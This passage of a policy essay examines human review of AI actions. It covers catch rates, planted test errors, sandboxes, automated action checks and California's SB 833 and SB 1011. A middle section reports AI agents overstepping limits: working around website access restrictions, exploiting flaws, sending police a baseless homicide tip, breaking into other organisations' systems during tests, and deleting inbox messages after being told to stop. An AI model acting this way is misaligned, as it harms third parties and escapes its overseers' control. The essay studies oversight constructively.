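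Planting errors is probably the most useful remedy for a regulator, because it measures the catch rate directly and needs few trials. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous commands would miss three planted ones in a row about 0.1% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% would do so about 65% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

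Adding friction, such as a question in every prompt, is riskier because it would probably lead more users to switch the prompts off. It makes sense only for a few important actions. Having someone other than the person who benefits review the actions is sensible in a bank or a power company, but a programmer working alone has nobody else to ask.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. They accept that better tools will help, but doubt that any interface can make up for long sessions or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

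### Fewer prompts, tighter limits and automatic checks

Showing people fewer prompts does not by itself make them read the ones that remain. In Yan's study, standing rules cut prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but users approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions themselves. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off those decisions until the agent was already working.

Limiting what an agent can access is more promising. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can work freely but cannot access files or networks outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. But someone has to set the sandbox's limits correctly, and an agent that needs the internet for its task cannot be fully enclosed.

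A user can also grant narrower permissions, such as permanent permission to edit one folder rather than any file. In the trial reported in *Options, Not Clicks*, boundaries like this let 41.9% of actions proceed without a new prompt.

For actions outside such limits, another AI model can compare the proposed action with what the user asked for. Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has done this by default for new sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic has published error rates from several tests, the first three of an earlier version:

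| Test | Actions | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks from an outside firm, after improvements | Not stated | 7% missed |

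The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of these but also the least certain. It comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up some changes is not permission to overwrite a project's history. Users know what they meant, and this kind of independent information is what makes a human reviewer valuable. Asking them about a few such actions is therefore a better use of their attention than asking about every action.

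Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weak evidence that the check prevented harm, because users chose their own mode and may have done riskier work in one than the other.

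How easily an action can be undone is a good guide to whether it should require human approval. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad edit, but they may not be able to recover a deleted database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The low average catch rate doesn't undermine this recommendation, because a single irreversible failure can do more harm than many wasted reviews.

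### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents' actions in 2026 show why people want a human check. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form, worked around access restrictions and exploited a software flaw on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, Claude told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that these incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

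It considered some earlier incidents more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI had made similar disclosures.

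Human approval would probably have stopped the homicide tip, since anyone who read it would have known that the model had witnessed nothing. It might not have prevented the four break-ins. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. A reviewer who also believed it was in a simulation would have had little reason to refuse approval.

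The number of tests is another obstacle. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to have approved every action in them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October disclosures. This limits what a model can reach, however many actions it takes. But the four break-ins happened because such a limit had failed, which is a good reason to have a second safeguard.

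Reviewers do sometimes block an action. Anthropic's 52 real cases include actions that employees refused when the agent proposed them, though Anthropic does not say how many. An enforced approval prompt is also much stronger than an instruction telling the agent to ask first. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop.

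### California's proposal for critical infrastructure

In February 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced Senate Bill 833, which would have required human approval of individual AI actions in critical infrastructure such as dams, power and transport. A later version of the bill, in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), covered state agencies that use AI to run or control access to such systems. A person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the AI carried it out.

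The one exception was that an agency could review the AI system's actions periodically instead if its oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. *SB 833* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that this was meant to give agencies flexibility. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, argued that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure".

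The Senate passed the bill 37–0. It then stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which postponed a hearing on 29 August 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) lists no later action.

Traffic signals are an ordinary test case for the bill, since California's transport department has been trying out AI that adjusts their timing to live traffic. Suppose the AI controls 200 junctions and changes each one every five minutes. At 15 seconds per approval, the 2,400 approvals an hour would keep ten people continuously busy. They would have little information beyond the traffic data the AI had already used. The agency would almost certainly invoke the exception, and rightly. It could instead have an engineer approve the minimum and maximum green times once, and let the AI adjust the signals within those limits.

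Approval makes more sense for slow, consequential decisions. If an AI proposes closing a bridge for repairs next month, an engineer has weeks to check the plan, and a day's delay does no harm.

The emergency test comes from McNerney's second attempt, Senate Bill 1011, which concerned gas and electricity utilities. As introduced in February 2026, it required a person to approve every output of a "high-risk" automated system. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) warned that this could stop utilities from using valves that shut off gas automatically in an earthquake. The bill defined "high-risk" systems broadly enough to include such equipment even if it used no AI.

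An earthquake, like the San Francisco blackout, can produce many approval requests at once. If 200 gas valves need to close and five operators each take 30 seconds to approve a closure, the last valve closes after 20 minutes, and gas can escape from broken pipes in the meantime. Closing a valve unnecessarily leaves customers without gas for a while, but leaving one open can cause an explosion, so the safe default is to close it without waiting for approval.

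Senate Bill 833 would have handled a similar valve better, but only if the agency had approved an exception before the earthquake. The bill also based exceptions on whether approval would disrupt the AI system, when the test should have been whether delay would endanger people. An agency could therefore have dropped the approval requirement for a dangerous action merely because approval was inconvenient. Real-time monitoring would have continued, but the bill did not explicitly require the monitor to be able to stop the system.

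In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin criticizes such laws more broadly for requiring a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. Senate Bill 833 did require annual training, but only for the employee who administered the oversight arrangements, and that employee did not have to be the one approving actions.

Legislators rewrote Senate Bill 1011 in response to the objections. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the amended version would have required the California Public Utilities Commission to set rules by 2028 for human review of high-risk uses, possibly case by case. The commission could then have treated an earthquake valve differently from a maintenance plan. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the definition of AI could cover decades-old control systems. LegiScan's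 *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request.

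## How to write an oversight rule that adds less risk than it removes

The amended Senate Bill 1011 would have left the details of human review to a state commission. Whether a rule reduces total risk depends largely on those details. Whoever writes them must make nine main choices, and a careless choice lets organisations comply easily without protecting anyone.

### State the reviewer's task and test it

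An oversight rule should name the errors that matter, because reviewers who don't know which errors to look for will miss many of them. It should also require organisations to measure how often reviewers catch those errors and how often they wrongly override the AI. A regulator who doesn't know how many errors reviewers miss can't tell whether they are really reviewing the AI's output or only doing so on paper.

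*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for describing the oversight task. An organisation writes down what each overseer is responsible for, what they have the authority to do and when they should step in. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. Filling in the template takes little effort, but an organisation can also copy one from a consultant and forget about it, so the rule needs the measurements too.

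Airports already measure catch rates by planting false threats. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the FAA was introducing software that shows baggage screeners false images of guns and other threats among the real X-rays and records whether they report them. The European Commission's (2015) aviation security rules require the equipment to give no sign that a false image is coming and to keep each screener's results for at least a year.

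*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that these scores reflect real performance. They analysed 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners who were better at spotting the false images were also more likely to pass the covert tests, although scores on the false images were higher overall. A regulator could therefore use planted errors to compare reviewers or follow them over time, but should expect reviewers to catch fewer real errors than planted ones.

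It takes many tests to judge one person fairly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, the airport would have needed 214 per screener on average. By the last six months of the study, most screeners scored so highly that the test no longer separated them well, which raised the number needed to 324. Most screeners (82%) had not seen that many.

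Similar numbers apply to people who review an AI. With 100 planted errors, an organisation can estimate a catch rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points. Estimating a wrongful override rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 outputs known to be correct. Small organisations would have to pool the results of several reviewers. The airport system could not measure false alarms, so an oversight rule that copied it would reward reviewers who reject everything.

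Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert. The airport aimed to put false threats in 2.9% of bags, partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see. If an AI makes errors in 1% of cases, planting errors in another 2.9% would almost quadruple the number a reviewer encounters. The catch rate measured during these tests might fall if they stopped.

The obvious way to game the test is to plant easy errors. This can also happen by accident. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate 600 of the false images. About a third looked technically wrong or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images that placed a threat among loose items in a tray and 8% of those that placed it in a bag.

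A regulator could supply test cases based on errors that the AI has made in the past. These will probably still be too easy, because they include only the errors that someone eventually noticed. The organisation also has to stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it. This is simple when the error is in an invented benefit claim, but planting one in a moving car would be dangerous, so remote workers for driverless taxis would need to be tested on recorded or simulated scenes.

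### Compare the AI alone, the person alone and both together

A legislator who requires human review without first comparing how well the AI and a person each do the task alone may be adding a person to a task that the AI does better. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to such tasks usually made the results worse.

Comparing the reviewed system with the AI alone can take little work, because the two can differ only in the outputs that the reviewer changed. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and the reviewer corrects 50 of them but makes 99 correct outputs wrong. An independent expert can find out whether review helps by checking the 149 changes instead of all 10,000 cases. A random sample of about 70 changes would have roughly an 80% chance of showing convincingly that most of them were for the worse.

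Measuring how well people do without the AI takes more work, because some of them have to decide cases unaided and someone has to establish the right answer to each case. In bail decisions, nobody can fully establish it. Where there is no agreed right answer, comparing error rates cannot justify requiring a reviewer or removing one.

An organisation that wants a particular result can skew the trial by choosing easy cases, using its best reviewers or running it on quiet days. A regulator can limit this by drawing the cases at random from recent work and requiring a new trial after a major update. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of such trials, which would let outsiders question the choice of cases.

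### Send people the cases where they do better

A person may improve some of an AI's decisions even if reviewing all of them does harm. Suppose the same AI flags 1,000 of its 10,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The reviewer again catches half of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct outputs:

1. Among the flagged cases, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 60 errors.
2. The reviewer also spoils about nine of the 940 correct outputs.
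3. The other 9,000 cases, which nobody reviews, still contain 40 errors.
4. The total is 30 + 9 + 40, or about 79 errors.

Full review would increase the number of errors from 100, with no review, to 149. Selective review works here because 6% of the flagged outputs are wrong, well above the break-even rate of just under 2%. Only 0.4% of the others are wrong, so reviewing them as well would correct 20 errors and introduce about 90.

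The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the flags:

| Errors among the 1,000 flagged cases | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 45 | 9 | 64 |
| 60 | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | 95 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10, as in a random selection | 5 | 10 | 105 |

Review helps only if flagged cases contain errors at about twice the rate of randomly selected ones. The EDPS warns against assuming that they will, because a system may not detect that a case is beyond its abilities, or may detect the uncertainty but have no way to hand the case over.

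Good flags may not be enough if reviewers find the same cases difficult as the AI does. If the reviewer's catch rate on the 60 flagged errors is 20% instead of 50%, the total is 97, hardly better than no review. Reviewers may also change more outputs when they know the AI was unsure. If they spoil 5% of the correct flagged outputs, the total rises to 117. It therefore makes sense to choose cases for review partly by what the person knows and the AI doesn't, as when a child protection worker has heard an allegation that the score leaves out.

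No study has tested selective review in quite this form, but two studies give it some support. The Swedish mammogram trial used a second reader only for images with high risk scores, and it found more cancers with less work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline grades, though the workshops did not test whether they caught more errors that way.

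Selective review leaves 40 errors that no one has a chance to stop. If those errors are much more harmful than the ones a reviewer would introduce, reviewing all 10,000 cases can still be better. In Europe, the unreviewed decisions may count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the organisation would need a legal basis for them.

An organisation could save money by setting the system to flag almost nothing. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases makes this harder to hide. At the rates in the example, a sample of 500 would contain about two errors, too few to measure small changes, but it would contain about 24 if a faulty update added 400 unflagged errors. The European Commission's rules for airport security include a similar safeguard. They allow software to clear some X-ray images without a screener, but they also require certain metal detectors to be able to pick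 out a percentage of people who did not set off the alarm.

### Set response times, surge capacity and a safe default

The San Francisco blackout is the main reason to regulate waiting times. The average response time would have looked fine for months beforehand, so a rule should limit how long most requests can wait during a specified emergency, such as a power cut that affects every car in a city at once. The organisation should have to show that it can meet this limit, for instance in a drill.

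Employing enough people is expensive, because a team large enough for two and a half times the usual demand would be idle 60% of the time on an ordinary day. The rule should therefore let an organisation meet the limit by reducing the number of requests, provided it shows that this doesn't cause more accidents. A strict time limit also gives reviewers a reason to approve cases without reading them. Inspectors can detect this by planting errors during the drill as well as on quiet days.

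Some requests will still go unanswered, so the rule has to say what happens to them. Under the EU's baggage rules, if a screener cannot decide whether a bag contains a prohibited item, the airport must reject the bag or screen it again. This is a sensible default because delaying a bag does much less harm than letting a bomb through. A driverless car has no single safe default, since stopping is safe in a parking space but dangerous in front of an ambulance.

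The default outcome when no reviewer responds should not reward the organisation that employs the reviewers. For example, an insurer that is allowed to treat unanswered claims as denied saves money by hiring too few doctors to review them. If unanswered claims are approved instead, the insurer has a reason to answer promptly, though it may pay some invalid ones.

### Say whose instruction prevails

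The Überlingen collision shows why a rule should settle in advance which instruction takes priority, and why the people involved should practise following it. The instruction with priority will sometimes be wrong. Drafters can allow exceptions, but people must then interpret each exception when they have only seconds to act. In slower work, such as reviewing a benefit claim, a second person has time to settle a disagreement.

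The law must also protect the reviewer's authority from managers. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career under productivity targets. A manager can easily evade a ban on punishing overrides by giving a bad appraisal for slowness instead. Inspectors could compare the appraisals of reviewers who often override with those of reviewers who rarely do. They would also need to know whose overrides were correct, because an employer should be free to retrain someone who keeps overriding good outputs.

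### Limit the workload and preserve practice

People get tired of checking, as Anthropic's testers did within a single coding session. The EU's aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from it. An airport therefore needs the equivalent of one and a half people to keep one screen staffed all day. Screeners can spend much of the time between sessions on other jobs at the checkpoint.

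Little evidence supports a limit of exactly 20 minutes. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time and that many airports would find longer sessions practical. A law on AI review should not copy the number for other work. It could require organisations to find out when their own reviewers' catch rates begin to fall and set the limit accordingly. A time limit alone would still let employers demand more cases per minute.

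Over months or years, the reviewer may lose the skill needed to judge the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, recommends regular practice without the AI, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether this loss occurs, so regular practice is a reasonable but unproven precaution.

Practice on real cases can cause harm. Suppose people working alone get 3% of cases wrong and the AI gets 1% wrong. Deciding 500 of 10,000 cases without the AI would add ten errors. Reviewers could avoid most of these by recording their own decision first and comparing it with the AI's before anything takes effect, or by practising on old cases. Employers may treat practice as a formality, so the rule should require tests of whether reviewers can still do the task unaided, instead of a set number of training hours.

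### Use audits and appeals that don't hold up every decision

Audits can find patterns that are invisible in a single case. An auditor with a year's decisions can see that the system rejects too many women, which a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may never notice. Audits don't delay decisions, but they find errors only after the harm has happened. Finding an error late is acceptable if it is a wrongly calculated fee that the agency can refund, but not if it is an unnecessary operation.

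Auditors need to examine some of the decisions in which people agreed with the machine, as well as how often they agreed. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the police were right to follow them.

An organisation that chooses and pays its own auditor can usually find a friendly one. Laux proposes fixed terms or rotation for auditors. This would reduce the problem, but new auditors would regularly have to learn how the system works.

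Appeals catch individual mistakes that an audit sample misses. Since few people appeal, a successful appeal should require the organisation to check other people's cases for the same mistake, which Australia's welfare department failed to do. Organisations might settle strong appeals before a ruling to avoid this duty, so it should cover settlements too.

### Put duties on developers as well as users

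A hospital can train its doctors and give them enough time, but it usually can't repair the AI. If the law regulates only the hospital, the developer may leave more of the safety work to the doctors. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

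*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically how regulating the wrong party can make a product less safe. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general AI system and a second company adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Safer products earn more, and the companies share the revenue.

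Let b be the level of safety that the developer provides and t the final level after the second company's work. In the simplest version, the product earns t, the developer spends b² on safety and the second company spends (t − b)². If they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

- **Developer:** t/2 − b²
- **Second company:** t/2 − (t − b)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the second company to reach at least 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the second company must make up the difference and still earns a tiny profit by doing so:

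| Minimum required by law | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the second company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the second company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. With a minimum just above 0.375, the developer would still gain by doing nothing, and final safety would fall by about a quarter. When the law sets high enough minimums for both companies, the product becomes safer and both earn more than without regulation. Neither would invest that much voluntarily, because each would be tempted to rely on the other's investment.

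The result holds for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, but only under the model's assumptions about costs. Laufer and colleagues did not model human review, and they assumed that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly. A developer that sells to thousands of customers may also keep its product safe to protect its reputation. The model is therefore a warning about incentives, and the size of the effect in a real market is unknown.

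The AI Act already divides duties between developers and the organisations that use their systems. It could also require developers to supply what reviewers need to work well, including reliable flags, a way to plant test cases and notice of updates that may change the error rate. These duties matter even more for software agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone.

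Small developers may struggle to pay for these features. A developer could also evade responsibility with a contract or manual telling customers to check everything. A law can prevent this by stating that such instructions do not excuse a known fault, but a harmed person still has to prove the fault. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), in February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have changed court procedures to address problems of evidence about AI.

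### Set a review date and conditions for change

Drafters can't know when an improving AI will make a review requirement harmful, but they can say what evidence would justify relaxing it. For the reviewer in the example, full review stops reducing errors when fewer than 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong. If the AI's true error rate is 1%, a random sample of 1,000 cases would have about an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is below 2%. If some errors are much more harmful than others, the condition for relaxing review has to give the more harmful ones more weight.

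The rule should also say when to restore or tighten review, for example when the error rate in the random sample rises or an update changes the system substantially. The error rate for restoring review should be somewhat higher than the rate for lifting it, so that chance variation doesn't switch the requirement on and off every few months. Keeping reviewers available in case the requirement returns costs money, but an organisation that dismisses them all could take months to replace them.

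Europe's aviation rules contain a useful model for trials. A country may test a new screening method for up to 18 months, with a possible extension of 12 months. It must first send the Commission a request and explain how it will maintain the overall level of security. If the Commission does not answer within three months, the country may begin. The country must then report at least every six months, and the Commission can have the trial suspended if it is not satisfied with the results.

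An oversight rule has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the review date. Companies benefit from delaying the review if the requirement expires automatically, and so do people whose jobs depend on the requirement if it continues automatically. A requirement meant to prevent irreversible harm should usually continue until someone has examined the evidence. But if the requirement is itself suspected of causing such harm, for example by keeping safer cars off the road, the regulator should at least have to publish its reasons for keeping it.

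### Are measured rules easier to evade?

A great advantage of simply requiring a human is that almost anyone can check whether one is there. Rules that rely on measurement involve samples, thresholds and exceptions, and the company usually knows more about these than the inspector does. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that regulators find it hard to define clear criteria for compliance. Senate Bill 833 shows how a loose exception can undo a rule.

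But plain requirements are easy to evade too, as Cigna's batch denials showed. A company has to falsify or manipulate records to fake a catch rate, which leaves evidence, but it may comply fully with the law by putting an inattentive person in front of a screen. The plain rule is therefore simpler to enforce, but enforcing it may achieve very little.

The objection is stronger for small organisations. An agency that makes 200 decisions a year with a 1% error rate will make about two errors, too few for any statistical test to show whether its reviewer is helping. It can use evidence from larger agencies that run the same system on similar cases. Where no such evidence exists, the best available rule is probably a plain requirement for human review, with enough time for the reviewer and an appeal for the person affected.

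Larger organisations could start from the same requirement and earn an exemption by showing, on cases the regulator has chosen, that another arrangement does less harm. This puts the burden of proof on the organisations, which have the data and stand to save money, much as Green would have agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Drafters should reverse that burden where waiting for a person is more likely to cause serious harm than acting without one. For example, a utility should not need an exemption to let its gas valves close automatically in an earthquake.
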